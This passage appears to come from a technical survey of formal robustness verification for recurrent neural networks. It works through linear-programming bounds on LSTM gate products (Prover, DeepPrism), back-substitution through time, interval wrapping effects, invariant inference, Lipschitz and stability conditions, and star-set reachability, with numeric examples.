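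Du and colleagues say that POPQORN relies on interval arithmetic and fails to capture correlations between variables. That is too strong, since POPQORN's planes do express each product in terms of x and y, and through them in terms of the input. In their headline comparison, Du and colleagues certified radii 1.86 times as large as POPQORN's on average, but for a plain recurrent network. Such a network has no gates, so the figure reflects better bounds on tanh and does not measure the quality of the planes for products.

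### Prover: a linear program and a shift

Prover, by Ryou and colleagues, returns to numerical optimisation but makes the problem much easier. Ideally, the lower plane would leave as little volume as possible between itself and the surface:

minimise ∫ [σ(x)·tanh(y) − (A·x + B·y + C)] over the rectangle,
subject to A·x + B·y + C ≤ σ(x)·tanh(y) at every point of it.

The constraint covers infinitely many points. Prover instead draws n points (xᵢ, yᵢ) at random from the rectangle and solves

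minimise Σᵢ [σ(xᵢ)·tanh(yᵢ) − (A·xᵢ + B·yᵢ + C)],
subject to A·xᵢ + B·yᵢ + C ≤ σ(xᵢ)·tanh(yᵢ) for i = 1, …, n.

At each sampled point, the product has a known value. Only A, B and C are unknown, and they appear linearly, so this is a linear program with three variables. Standard solvers find its exact optimum quickly. A second linear program gives the upper plane. Ryou and colleagues used 100 points in their experiments.

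The resulting plane may cross the surface between sampled points. For example, if we sample only the four corners of the square from −1 to 1, one optimal upper plane is 0.381y + 0.176. This plane lies on or above the surface at all four corners, but at x = 1 and y = 0.85 the surface is 0.0056 above it. A proof based on this plane would be unsound, even though the error is tiny.

Prover repairs the plane by moving it up or down without changing its tilt. For a lower plane, define the gap

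F(x, y) = σ(x)·tanh(y) − (A·x + B·y + C),

find its smallest value Δ over the entire rectangle, and replace C by C + Δ. If the plane pokes through the surface anywhere, Δ is negative and the plane moves down just far enough. In the four-corner example, the upper plane moves up by 0.0056.

This works only if Δ is the true minimum, which more sampling couldn't guarantee. Ryou and colleagues use the fact that a smooth function on a rectangle reaches its minimum at a corner or at a stationary point along an edge or in the interior. They substitute s = σ(x) to reduce each case to an equation in one unknown.

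| Where the minimum may lie | Equation to solve |
| --- | --- |
| At a corner | None |
| On an edge where x is fixed | tanh²(y) = 1 − B/σ(x) |
| On an edge where y is fixed | s(1 − s) = A/tanh(y) |
| In the interior | s⁴ − (2 + B)s³ + (1 + 2B)s² − Bs − A² = 0 |

Setting both partial derivatives of F to zero and eliminating tanh(y) gives the interior equation, which has at most four roots. Prover evaluates F at every solution inside the rectangle and at the corners, and takes the smallest value as Δ.

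The product with the old cell state, σ(x)·y, is simpler. Its graph is saddle-shaped everywhere, so the gap can't have a minimum in the interior. Along an edge where x is fixed, the gap is linear in y, so its minimum is at a corner. The overall minimum is therefore either at a corner or at a solution of s(1 − s) = A/y on one of the two edges where y is fixed.

Sampling affects only how tight the planes are, and Ryou and colleagues show that with enough points the program's optimum comes arbitrarily close to the ideal one with high probability. Soundness comes entirely from the shift, so a bad sample can prevent a proof but can't produce a false one. This guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but LeCates and Wu acknowledge that the leading verifiers, including Luna, compute in floating point and are sound only up to rounding errors.

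### The one-cell example

Prover's planes can now be tried on the two-unit cell, where intervals gave a margin of −0.301. For h₂ = σ(o₂)·tanh(c₂), Ryou and colleagues obtain the lower plane

h₂ ≥ 0.04·o₂ + 0.46·c₂ + 0.01.

The pre-activation o₂ runs from 0.4 to 1.6, and c₂ actually runs from 0.227 to 0.767. Both variables are positive on this rectangle, so the surface is concave in each of them, and the smallest gap between the surface and the plane must lie at a corner. That gap is 0.003, at the corner where both variables are lowest, so the plane is valid.

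The paper prints a different range for c₂, from −0.79 to 0.62, which must be a mistake because the plane isn't valid there. At o₂ = 1.6 and c₂ = −0.79, the plane's height is −0.289, which is above the product, −0.548.

The proof needs three more planes. Since h₁ enters the margin with a minus sign, the verifier needs an upper plane for it. All the coefficients are rounded to two decimals.

| Quantity | Bound |
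| --- | --- |
| h₂ | At least 0.04·o₂ + 0.46·c₂ + 0.01 |
| c₂ | At least 0.07·i₂ + 0.27·g₂ + 0.09 |
| h₁ | At most −0.09·o₁ + 0.66·c₁ + 0.14 |
| c₁ | At most −0.04·i₁ + 0.38·g₁ + 0.25 |

Back-substitution inserts the bounds for c₁ and c₂, then replaces every pre-activation of unit 1 by x and every pre-activation of unit 2 by 0.5x + 1. This gives

h₂ − h₁ ≥ 0.196·(0.5x + 1) − 0.134x − 0.254 = −0.036x − 0.057.

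The right-hand side is lowest at x = 1.2, where it is −0.10. Ryou and colleagues report −0.11, and rounding can explain the difference. (Their derivation also contains an intermediate constant of −0.10 where these coefficients give about −0.25.) Both minimums are negative, so the bound does not yet prove the cell robust.

The planes have still recovered half of what the intervals lost. The guaranteed margin rose from −0.30 to −0.10, against a true minimum of 0.10. The true margin is smallest at x = 1.2, the same input at which the bound is lowest, so it is possible to see where the remaining 0.20 goes:

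- The upper bound on h₁ is too high by 0.03.
- The lower bound on h₂ is too low by 0.17. Of this, 0.11 comes from the plane for h₂ itself and 0.06 from the plane for c₂.

The plane for h₂ is close to the surface where o₂ and c₂ are small, and far below it at x = 1.2, where both are largest. Ryou and colleagues call these bounds optimal because they leave the smallest average gap over the rectangle. But this proof depends on the gap near one corner, so a plane with a larger average gap could work better. Their refinement step is based on this idea.

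### DeepPrism: volume and surface area

DeepPrism, by Lin and colleagues, changes what the linear program minimises. The two planes and the vertical walls on the rectangle's four sides enclose a solid, which they call a truncated rectangular prism. Its volume is the area of the rectangle times the distance between the planes at the centre. The volume-based version of their method minimises this distance under the same constraints, which keep the lower plane below the surface and the upper plane above it.

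Lin and colleagues argue that Prover loses precision because it solves for the two planes separately and ignores the relationship between them. Their program solves for all six coefficients at once, but none of its constraints involves both planes, and its objective is a term for the upper plane minus a term for the lower one. Solving it jointly therefore gives the same planes as solving two separate programs.

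The volume objective isn't really new either. The average height of a plane over a rectangle equals its height at the centre, so minimising the volume between plane and surface, as Prover does in its ideal form, also minimises the distance at the centre. Lin and colleagues observe that the two measures converge as the number of samples grows. The practical advantage of Lin and colleagues' objective is that it doesn't depend on which points the sampler drew.

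What sets DeepPrism apart is a second term, which stands in for the surface area of the prism. The true area involves square roots and would make the program nonlinear. As a substitute, Lin and colleagues take each plane's height at its four corners, measure how far each differs from the height at the centre, and add up the eight differences. The program becomes

minimise α·height + (1 − α)·sum,

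where "height" is the distance between the planes at the centre, "sum" is the total of the eight differences, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The second term penalises steep planes.

To choose α, they tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001 and kept the one with the highest average margin, which was 0.674. They interpret this as a slight preference for volume, but the formula suggests another explanation. If a plane rises by p from the centre to the middle of one side and by q from the centre to the middle of an adjacent side, its corners differ from the centre by ±p ± q, and the four absolute differences add up to four times the larger of |p| and |q|. If a horizontal upper plane is then tilted so that p and q both equal m, its centre can drop by at most 2m, because the plane must still clear the highest point of the surface. The tilt therefore lowers the first term by at most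 2αm and raises the second by 4(1 − α)m.

For any α below 2/3, the penalty for tilting the planes exceeds the benefit, so the best planes are flat and the program would return plain interval bounds. If the code follows the printed formula, 0.674 is just above the point where tilting helps, and DeepPrism is strongly biased towards shallow planes.

The table below compares the enclosures in this section on the square from −1 to 1. It lists their height at the centre, which is proportional to volume, and the lower bounds they give in two situations. In the first, y equals x. In the second, x and y vary independently, but a later layer subtracts 0.4y from the product. The DeepPrism row uses the exact optimum of the printed objective, without sampling.

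| Enclosure | Height at centre | Bound if y = x | Bound on the product minus 0.4y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat: ±0.557 | 1.114 | −0.557 | −0.957 |
| Parallel: 0.384y ± 0.18 | 0.360 | −0.564 | −0.196 |
| Tilted, smallest volume: ±(0.13x + 0.177) + 0.25y | 0.354 | −0.297 | −0.457 |
| DeepPrism, α = 0.674: ±(0.154x + 0.249) + 0.154y | 0.498 | −0.249 | −0.649 |
| True minimum | | −0.207 | −0.195 |

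DeepPrism's planes enclose about 40% more volume than the smallest-volume pair, yet they give the best bound when y equals x. When the later layer subtracts 0.4y, they are worse than both the parallel and the smallest-volume pairs, and the parallel pair is almost exact. We cannot predict which planes will suit a given proof from any measure of the prism's size, because that depends on what the rest of the network does with the product. Whether shallow planes are better on average therefore has to be tested by experiment.

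DeepPrism's constraints, like Prover's, must hold at every point of the rectangle, but a linear program can enforce them only at sampled points. Lin and colleagues explain that sampling alone can't guarantee soundness and that the planes must be offset afterwards, and they refer to Prover's procedure for doing this. The offset step doesn't use the objective, and it makes any planes the program returns valid.

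For their main comparison on MNIST, Lin and colleagues used a one-layer LSTM with four frames and 32 hidden units, and set the perturbation radius to 0.012. They gave each verifier a single pair of planes per product, without dividing the rectangle into regions. RNN-Guard, the third verifier, uses a refined type of zonotope.

| Verifier | Inputs proved robust |
| --- | --- |
| RNN-Guard | 40% |
| Prover | 45% |
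| DeepPrism | 83% |

Every row uses the same network and radius, so the extra proofs come from the verifier, not from a more robust network. The paper doesn't state the number of test images, but a difference of 38 percentage points would be hard to attribute to chance even with a few dozen.

The cause of the improvement is less certain. Since the volume term is nearly equivalent to Prover's objective, most of the gain should come from the penalty on steep planes. The comparison doesn't include a version of DeepPrism with only the volume term, which would have tested this. The gain also varies a great deal between tasks. On both speech datasets that Lin and colleagues tried, DeepPrism and Prover were within three percentage points of each other at every noise level.

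## Carrying the bounds through the sequence

The lines and planes that bound one step depend on the range of each pre-activation, and from the second step on, that range depends on the previous hidden state. A verifier therefore has to process the steps in order, and the tightness of its final bounds depends on what information it keeps from earlier steps.

### Two steps of a simple network

Ko and colleagues introduce the calculation on a recurrent network without gates. With two steps and a final linear layer, the network is

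h₁ = tanh(W x₁ + R h₀ + b),
h₂ = tanh(W x₂ + R h₁ + b),
M = v·h₂ + d.

They bound each class score separately. Here M is the margin between two classes, but the steps are the same. The aim is a lower bound on M.

Write z₁ and z₂ for the pre-activation vectors, and suppose the verifier already has limits on every entry. Each unit at each step then has two lines,

α_L·z + β_L ≤ tanh(z) ≤ α_U·z + β_U.

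The margin contains a term vⱼ·tanh(z₂ⱼ) for each unit j. If vⱼ is positive, the lower line for tanh gives a lower bound on the term. If vⱼ is negative, multiplying by it reverses the inequality, so the verifier must use the upper line. Let λ₂ and μ₂ hold the slopes and intercepts it picks. Then

M ≥ a₂·z₂ + v·μ₂ + d, with a₂ = v ⊙ λ₂.

Inserting the definition of z₂ gives

M ≥ a₂W x₂ + a₂R h₁ + a₂·b + v·μ₂ + d.

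This has the same form as the starting expression, with a₂R in place of v. The verifier repeats the procedure at step 1, now picking lines by the signs of the entries of a₂R. With a₁ = (a₂R) ⊙ λ₁, the result is

M ≥ a₁W x₁ + a₂W x₂ + K,

where K = a₁R h₀ + (a₁ + a₂)·b + a₂R·μ₁ + v·μ₂ + d contains no uncertain quantities. Hölder's inequality turns this into a number. If each frame may move by at most ε from its original value x̂ₜ in the L_p norm, then

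M ≥ a₁W x̂₁ + a₂W x̂₂ − ε‖a₁W‖_q − ε‖a₂W‖_q + K, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Each additional time step requires one more round of substitution. Lin and Hong write out the upper and lower bounds in the same way and start their refinement method from them.

The verifier finds the limits on z₂ by the same procedure, treating each entry of z₂ as if it were the output and substituting back to the input. It has to finish this for each step before starting the next, so a sequence of T steps takes 1 + 2 + … + T rounds.

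Here is a network with two units and arbitrary weights:

pₜ = tanh(xₜ + pₜ₋₁ − rₜ₋₁) and rₜ = tanh(0.5xₜ).

Both units start at zero, and the margin is M = p₂. The original frames are x̂₁ = 0 and x̂₂ = 1, and each may change by up to 0.5.

Since r₁ enters step 2 with a minus sign, the verifier needs a lower line for p₁ and an upper line for r₁. These are p₁ ≥ 0.943x₁ − 0.010 and r₁ ≤ 0.492x₁ + 0.002, so the pre-activation of p₂ satisfies

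z₂ = x₂ + p₁ − r₁ ≥ x₂ + 0.451x₁ − 0.012.

Its lowest possible value is 0.262, and the matching calculation for the upper limit gives 1.738. On that range, the chord of tanh gives M ≥ 0.463z₂ + 0.135. Substituting back,

M ≥ 0.463x₂ + 0.209x₁ + 0.129.

The right-hand side is 0.592 at the original frames. The perturbation can lower it by at most 0.5 × (0.463 + 0.209) = 0.336, so the margin is at least 0.256 and the prediction is robust.

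Intervals fail on the same network because they combine the lowest value of p₁, which occurs at x₁ = −0.5, with the highest value of r₁, which occurs at x₁ = 0.5. The table also includes a hybrid that needs less computation. It takes the range of z₂ from intervals and uses back-substitution only for the margin.

| Method | Range used for z₂ | Lower bound on the margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals throughout | −0.207 to 2.207 | −0.204 |
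| Hybrid | −0.207 to 2.207 | 0.025 |
| Back-substitution throughout | 0.262 to 1.738 | 0.256 |
| True values | 0.283 to 1.717 | 0.275 |

The hybrid still proves robustness, but it loses about nine tenths of the margin because its line for tanh has to cover too wide a range.

### What changes for an LSTM

An LSTM passes two vectors from step to step, so the bound carries one set of coefficients for hₜ and another for cₜ. Write o, f, i and g for the pre-activations of the output, forget, input and candidate gates. For a lower bound, one round of substitution goes as follows:

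1. Replace each product σ(o)·tanh(cₜ) in hₜ by its lower plane if its coefficient is positive and by its upper plane if it is negative. This produces coefficients for o and further coefficients for cₜ.
2. Add these to the coefficients that cₜ already has.
3. Replace the products σ(f)·cₜ₋₁ and σ(i)·tanh(g) in cₜ by planes, chosen by the sign of the total.
4. Write the four pre-activations in terms of xₜ and hₜ₋₁. The plane for σ(f)·cₜ₋₁ also leaves a coefficient on cₜ₋₁, so the expression is ready for the next round.

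The verifier has to add the contributions to a coefficient before it chooses planes. Suppose c₁ receives a coefficient of 0.5 from the forget gate at step 2 and −0.32 through h₁. The total is 0.18, so the verifier uses lower planes. If it treated the two contributions separately, it would use lower planes for the first and upper planes for the second, and the bound would be looser by 0.32 times the gap between the planes.

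The method works with any sound planes, including those that Prover finds by linear programming. But the planes for σ(f)·cₜ₋₁ depend on the range of the old cell state, so the verifier has to bound every cell state as well as every pre-activation. An LSTM also has more to relax, with three products per unit and step where a simple network has one tanh. With 32 units and 14 frames, that makes up to 1,344 products, each with two planes.

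### How errors accumulate

In the simple network, the final bound includes the gap between tanh and its line at step 1, multiplied by an entry of a₂R. Each additional step multiplies this gap by another slope and recurrent weight.

In a single unit with a slope of 0.9 at every step, a recurrent weight of 0.5 multiplies the error by 0.45 per step, so less than a thousandth of the first error remains after nine steps. With a recurrent weight of 1.2, the factor is 1.08 and the first error doubles over the same nine steps. Each step also adds its own error. If all ten errors start out equal, they add up to 1.8 times a single error with the smaller weight and 14.5 times with the larger one.

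Later errors are usually larger, because looser bounds give wider ranges. In the two-unit example, the lines for tanh are off by about 0.001 when the pre-activation runs from −0.25 to 0.25, and by about 0.009 when it runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Doubling the width of the range makes the error more than seven times as large.

An LSTM also carries an error in the cell state directly to the next time step, scaled by the forget gate. After nine steps, about 0.2% of the error remains if the forget gates stay near 0.5, and 91% remains if they stay near 0.99. An LSTM needs forget gates close to 1 to retain information for a long time, so a network with a long memory also retains the verifier's early errors.

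Ko and colleagues' MNIST results show how much this matters. They trained LSTMs with 32 hidden units that took each digit as 4, 7 or 14 frames. If the frames simply divide up the image, an L-infinity radius means the same in every row below.

| Frames | Average certified radius | Average perturbation an attack needed | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
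| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

When the sequence grows from 4 to 14 frames, the certified radius halves, but the attacks need slightly larger perturbations to succeed. The simplest explanation is that the bounds get looser, although a weak attack could hide a real loss of robustness. To tighten the bounds, Lin and Hong split the ranges of early neurons first, because tightening an early step also tightens the later ones.

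### Why intervals lose more

Intervals discard any relation between units, and in a recurrent network they do so again at every step. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, illustrate the damage with a linear system in two variables, adapted from the mathematician Ramon Moore:

pₜ = 0.6(pₜ₋₁ + rₜ₋₁) + 0.5xₜ,
rₜ = 0.6(rₜ₋₁ − pₜ₋₁) + 0.5xₜ.

Apart from the input, each step rotates the point (p, r) by 45 degrees and brings it 15% closer to zero. If every input lies between −ε and ε, the point stays within 4.7ε of zero. But an interval method tracks only separate ranges for p and r. If both lie within ρ of zero, it must allow for values up to 0.6(ρ + ρ) = 1.2ρ at the next step. Its bound grows to 13ε after 10 steps and 93ε after 20. This is called the wrapping effect, because the method wraps a new upright box around a rotated one at each step.

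Back-substitution avoids this by combining the steps before taking any worst case. Over two steps, the pₜ₋₂ terms cancel, leaving pₜ = 0.72rₜ₋₂ plus input terms, so the factor is 0.72 instead of the 1.2² = 1.44 that intervals give.

Xie and Alanwar also construct an LSTM with two hidden units and constant gates that has the same problem. The range of states it can actually reach shrinks in proportion to ε, but the interval bounds on its hidden state still widen to at least 0.94 for every positive ε. Reducing ε only delays this widening, by a roughly fixed number of steps for each tenfold reduction.

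Trained networks behave similarly. Xie and Alanwar trained two-layer LSTMs and GRUs (gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM) to classify film reviews, then perturbed the vector of one word at different distances from the end. By 16 words from the end, the median radius that intervals could certify had fallen to about a ten-thousandth of its value for the last word. From 128 words on, intervals certified nothing. For the median review, small changes in the real network died out, while the interval bounds grew by a factor of 1.2 to 2.3 per word.

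Back-substitution did much better. At a distance of 64 words, CROWN still certified at least a tenth of its last-word radius on every review tested, although each bound took minutes to compute. The hybrid from the earlier table certified none at that distance. On the LSTMs, zonotopes kept a tenth of their radius at distances up to 512 words for most reviews.

Intervals suit some recurrent networks. In Mamba and some other recent designs, each memory entry depends on its own previous value, multiplied by a nonnegative factor, and not on the other entries. Xie and Alanwar prove that intervals then lose no precision from one step to the next. The proof doesn't apply to an LSTM, because its gates take the whole hidden state as input.

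### Alternatives to linear bounds

Several other approaches carry information through time differently, and most of them don't yet work for LSTMs.

| Approach | Networks in the experiments | Use for LSTMs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrolling with an exact solver | ReLU | Only after approximating the gates |
| Bound Propagation through Time | Piecewise-linear | Possible, given bounds for the gates |
| Inferred invariants (RnnVerify) | ReLU | Left to future work |
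| Lipschitz bound by convex relaxation (RNN-SDP) | tanh, without gates | Would need a new treatment of the products |
| Input-to-state stability | LSTM | Direct, but doesn't establish robustness |

#### Exact encodings and Bound Propagation through Time

An unrolled ReLU network can be translated exactly into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose y = max(0, z) and z lies between l < 0 and u > 0. With a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, the constraints are

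y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ and y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

The constraints force y = z if δ = 1 and y = 0 if δ = 0, so a solver that finds no violation has proved the property with no relaxation error. However, eight units over 20 steps need up to 160 of these binary variables, which gives 2¹⁶⁰ combinations in the worst case. Methods that track exact regions have a similar problem. Liang and colleagues found that the number of corners of their polyhedra rises dramatically as the polyhedra pass through a ReLU network, so they replace these polyhedra with simpler, slightly larger ones.

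Sigmoids and gate products are curved, so an LSTM needs a piecewise-linear approximation first. A sound proof must account for the approximation error, and each linear piece adds cases to check.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, combine an exact encoding with a fast approximate method called Bound Propagation through Time. They study networks that control a system, such as a simulated lunar lander, so each action affects the next observation. The approximate method computes a box around all possible states at one step and uses it as the starting point for the next.

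Their example shows what this can lose. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and at each step

y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and zₜ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + zₜ₋₁).

Since y₂ is never smaller than y₁, z stays at zero. Interval bounds don't capture this relation and give upper limits for z of 1, 2 and 3 in the first three steps. Linear bounds within each step would reduce the growth to 0.5 per step, because y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. The limits would still grow, and the method would still pass only a box from step to step, so the wrapping effect applies.

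The boxes still help the exact solver, which can fix δ in advance if a box shows that a ReLU's input can't change sign. For the lunar lander, whose network had two recurrent layers of 32 units, Hosseini and colleagues checked whether the craft's angle would stay within a limit after a given number of steps. The boxes alone settled every case for one or two steps, and one of the three cases for three steps. The combined method settled all cases up to ten steps, while RNSVerify, the older unrolling tool, timed out from six steps on.

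Hosseini and colleagues can also prove some properties for an unlimited number of steps. They look for a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system can't leave. Using such a set, they proved that one small network would keep a simulated pole balanced indefinitely. Their framework allows LSTMs in principle, but it needs a piecewise-linear approximation of the gates, and they didn't test any LSTMs.

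#### Invariants

*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* avoids unrolling altogether. Its tool, RnnVerify, looks for an invariant, a bound on the memory that holds at the start and continues to hold after every step. Consider a single memory unit

mₜ = ReLU(mₜ₋₁ + xₜ), with m₀ = 0 and xₜ between −3 and 3.

The goal is to prove that m stays below 16 for five steps. The candidate invariant is mₜ ≤ 3t. It holds at t = 0, and if mₜ₋₁ ≤ 3(t − 1), then mₜ ≤ 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t. Therefore m never exceeds 15 in five steps. Each check involves only one copy of the network, with the old memory and the time t as extra inputs.

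RnnVerify searches for invariants of this linear form. With one memory unit, it finds the slope by binary search, raising it when the candidate isn't an invariant and lowering it when the candidate is an invariant but doesn't prove the property. With several units, each bound depends on the others, so a mixed-integer program finds an initial set of slopes for which all the bounds hold.

On a small speaker-recognition network, RnnVerify answered a query with 180 time steps in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify hadn't finished after 24 hours. The main benchmark has 2,850 queries, one for each combination of six ReLU networks, 25 inputs and the sequence lengths from 2 to 20. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of them, or 67%, and left the other 931 undecided.

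That benchmark is easier than it may sound. The networks have about 220 neurons each, but only one or two recurrent layers with 2, 4 or 8 memory units. Most of the other neurons are in ordinary layers after the recurrent ones. Each original input repeats the same frame at every step. Each query tests only whether the runner-up class can overtake the predicted one, so a proof doesn't rule out a switch to one of the other 18 speakers. The success rate fell for longer sequences because the linear bounds keep growing with t, while the real memory values tend to level off.

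An LSTM has an invariant of this form that requires no search. Its gates lie between 0 and 1 and its candidate between −1 and 1, so a cell state that starts at zero can't exceed t in size after t steps. This bound is too loose to prove much. If the forget gate never exceeds 0.9, the cell state can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in size, however long the sequence. A useful invariant would still have to be much tighter, and proving it would require a verifier that can handle the gate products within a single step.

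#### Lipschitz bounds

If a network has Lipschitz constant L, moving its input by a distance D moves its output by at most L·D. If both distances use the L2 norm and a classifier's top score leads the next by m, no perturbation smaller than m/(√2·L) can change the prediction. The same L applies to every input, so certifying another recording takes only one run of the network and a division.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer's method, RNN-SDP, computes such a limit for an unrolled tanh network. The slope of tanh is always between 0 and 1. If the input to one unit changes by Δz and its output by Δy, it follows that

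Δy·(Δz − Δy) ≥ 0.

The method multiplies each of these inequalities by a nonnegative weight, adds them up, and looks for the weights that give the smallest provable L. This search is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that solvers can optimise reliably.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained 100 networks to predict water levels in three connected tanks. They compared the certified L with the fastest change a gradient search could find, which is a lower bound on the true value. For a single step, the two differed by less than 1%. For long sequences, the certified value was about 30% higher. This gap is modest for 100 steps, but they had trained the networks to be stable by pushing the norm of the recurrent matrix below 1. Without some form of stability, L can grow indefinitely as the sequence gets longer.

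A global constant L is also the same for every input, so it must allow for the steepest part of tanh even when a unit is deep in the flat part and hardly responds to noise. Restricting the inputs to between −1 and 1 lowered the certified values by only 1.1% on average. For an LSTM, the basic inequality is not enough, because the slope of σ(f)·c with respect to f depends on the size of c.

#### Stability conditions for LSTMs

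Control engineers call a system input-to-state stable if the effect of its starting state fades and bounded inputs keep its state bounded. Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, derive a condition that guarantees this for an LSTM and involves only its weights. Suppose inputs lie between −1 and 1. For each of the forget, input and output gates, add up the absolute values of the weights and bias for every unit, take the largest total, and apply σ. This gives upper limits F, I and O on the three gates. The network is stable if

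(1 + O)·F < 1 and (1 + O)·I·‖R_g‖₁ < 1,

where ‖R_g‖₁ is the largest column sum of absolute values in the candidate gate's recurrent matrix. A user can check this after training or impose it during training.

The condition is restrictive. The totals can't be negative, so O is at least 0.5 and F must be below 2/3. Each step then keeps less than two thirds of the old memory, and less than 2% survives ten steps. An LSTM that has to retain information for longer can't meet the condition. Even the single unit in the opening example fails it, with O = 0.62, F = 0.77 and a product of 1.25. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails it may still be stable.

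Input-to-state stability also isn't the same as robustness, because it limits the size of the state rather than the difference between two runs with slightly different inputs. Incremental stability, a stronger version, does limit that difference, and Hamelbeck and Schiffer cite work that establishes it for some recurrent architectures.

Bonassi and colleagues acknowledge that their condition may give very loose limits on the output. For their test network, a five-cell LSTM that models a chemical plant, they used random simulation instead. After 2,964 runs, they could state with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ that a new run had at most a 1% chance of exceeding the largest output they had seen. That is useful for inputs drawn at random from the plant's normal operation, but gives no guarantee against an attacker who searches for inputs in the remaining 1%.

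## Representing the uncertainty as a star set

Back-substitution uses one upper and one lower bound for each nonlinear operation. A star set can keep several bounds as linear constraints on shared variables, and a linear program then finds the worst case that satisfies all of them. NNV, the MATLAB toolbox that Pal and Johnson extended to LSTMs, and StarV, a Python tool from 2025, are both built on star sets.

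A star has a centre c, basis vectors v₁, …, v_m, and a condition on the weights α₁, …, α_m, called the predicate. Pal and Johnson allow only linear constraints in the predicate, so a star is the set

{ c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m : Cα ≤ d }.

### Operations on a two-dimensional star

Let c = (2, 1), v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (1, 1), with the weights α₁ and α₂ both between −1 and 1. The star set is then a parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (4, 2) and (2, 2). It is also a zonotope, the representation that Cert-RNN uses. Adding the constraint α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1 cuts off the corner at (4, 2) and leaves a pentagon. No zonotope can describe this pentagon, because zonotopes are symmetric about their centres.

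A star can represent any bounded convex polyhedron. Conversely, a star with linear constraints is always convex, so it contains the line segment between any two of its points. This property will matter for the LSTM's products.

The first coordinate of the example is 2 + α₁ + α₂. Solving a linear program with all the constraints gives its range as 0 to 3. A verifier can also estimate the range from the limits on each weight alone, which takes far less computation but gives a looser range of 0 to 4.

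An affine map multiplies by a matrix W and adds a vector b. Writing V for the matrix of basis vectors,

W(c + Vα) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)α.

The result is another star with the same weights and constraints, so the operation is exact. NNV's developer guide *Adding New Set Types* implements it in three lines of code. In the example, the difference between the two coordinates is 1 + α₁, which ranges from 0 to 2. Subtracting the coordinates' separate ranges would give a wider range, from −2 to 3.

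To add two stars, NNV uses the Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one to every point of the other. It adds the centres, places the basis vectors side by side, and keeps both sets of constraints. The result is exact if the two quantities vary independently, but too large if they share weights. For example, 1 + α₁ and 1 − α₁ always add up to 2, but their Minkowski sum runs from 0 to 4. An LSTM's new cell state is a sum of two products that depend on the same frame and hidden state, so a verifier should keep the shared weights and add the matching basis vectors.

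To check a property, the verifier adds the condition for a violation to the constraints and uses a linear program to determine whether any weights satisfy them all. Suppose the difference 1 + α₁ must stay below 1.5. The verifier then adds the constraint α₁ ≥ 0.5, which some weights in the star satisfy. Since every operation so far was exact, those weights identify the inputs that cause the violation.

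This check can also compare two class scores at the same weights, which avoids the weakness of the interval test that Pal and Johnson use.

### Activation functions

Suppose a ReLU receives z = α₁, which lies between −1 and 1. The exact method splits the star into two stars. One has the constraint α₁ ≥ 0 and the output α₁, and the other has the constraint α₁ ≤ 0 and the output 0. Together they contain exactly the values the ReLU can produce.

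The approximate method keeps a single star and adds a new weight γ for the output, with three constraints:

γ ≥ 0, γ ≥ α₁ and γ ≤ 0.5(α₁ + 1).

These form a triangle around the bent line of the ReLU. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the options by checking one safety property on 45 ReLU networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Zonotopes proved two networks safe in 3 seconds, approximate stars proved 29 safe in 52 seconds, and exact stars proved 42 safe in 1,371 seconds and found the other three unsafe.

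Exact analysis requires piecewise linear activation functions, and sigmoid and tanh are not piecewise linear. For example, the segment of points (t, 2t) with t between 0 and 1 is a star. Applying the sigmoid to both coordinates bends it into a curve from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.731, 0.881). Stars are convex, and the only convex sets contained in this curve are single points, so no finite collection of stars can match it exactly.

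The verifier therefore has to enclose the curve. For the sigmoid between −1.2 and 1.2, it can introduce a weight s for the output and require

0.230z + 0.492 ≤ s ≤ 0.230z + 0.508,

which are the two lines from the earlier section on gates. It can also add the tangents at the two ends:

0.178z + 0.445 ≤ s ≤ 0.178z + 0.555.

At z = 1.2, the first upper line allows values up to 0.784. The second, the tangent, lowers this limit to 0.769, the sigmoid's actual value there. Back-substitution could use only one of these upper lines, but a star keeps both.

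In the 2020 description of NNV, Tran and colleagues list exact analysis only for ReLU and for a function that clips its input to between 0 and 1, and they list sigmoid and tanh under over-approximate analysis. Pal and Johnson nevertheless describe their LSTM experiments as "exact-star reachability analysis". That can't be literally true of a network with sigmoid and tanh gates, so the resulting sets are best treated as approximations.

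### Simple recurrent networks

*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) applies stars to recurrent ReLU networks without gates. At each step, the method multiplies the star for the old hidden state by the recurrent weights, adds the star for the new frame, and applies the ReLU. This Minkowski sum is exact because the noise on the new frame is independent of the earlier noise.

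Tran and colleagues say that this avoids unrolling the network. It does avoid building a larger network, but the star still records the whole history. With 40 values per frame, the star has 800 weights after 20 steps, plus constraints from the ReLUs at every step.

The exact version can also produce a great many stars, because any ReLU whose input may change sign splits a star in two. With n hidden units, p outputs and T steps, the worst case is 2^(Tn + p) stars. The actual number varied widely among the 25 inputs that Tran and colleagues tested on a small network:

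- Ten inputs still had a single star after 20 steps, and each took at most 0.03 seconds.
- One input went from 3 stars after five steps to 4,181 after 20, and took 378 seconds.

For that last input, the number of stars grew by a factor of about 1.6 per step. At that rate, 40 steps would produce about 60 million stars. At 20 steps, the exact method was still about ten times faster than RNSVerify on average over the 25 inputs.

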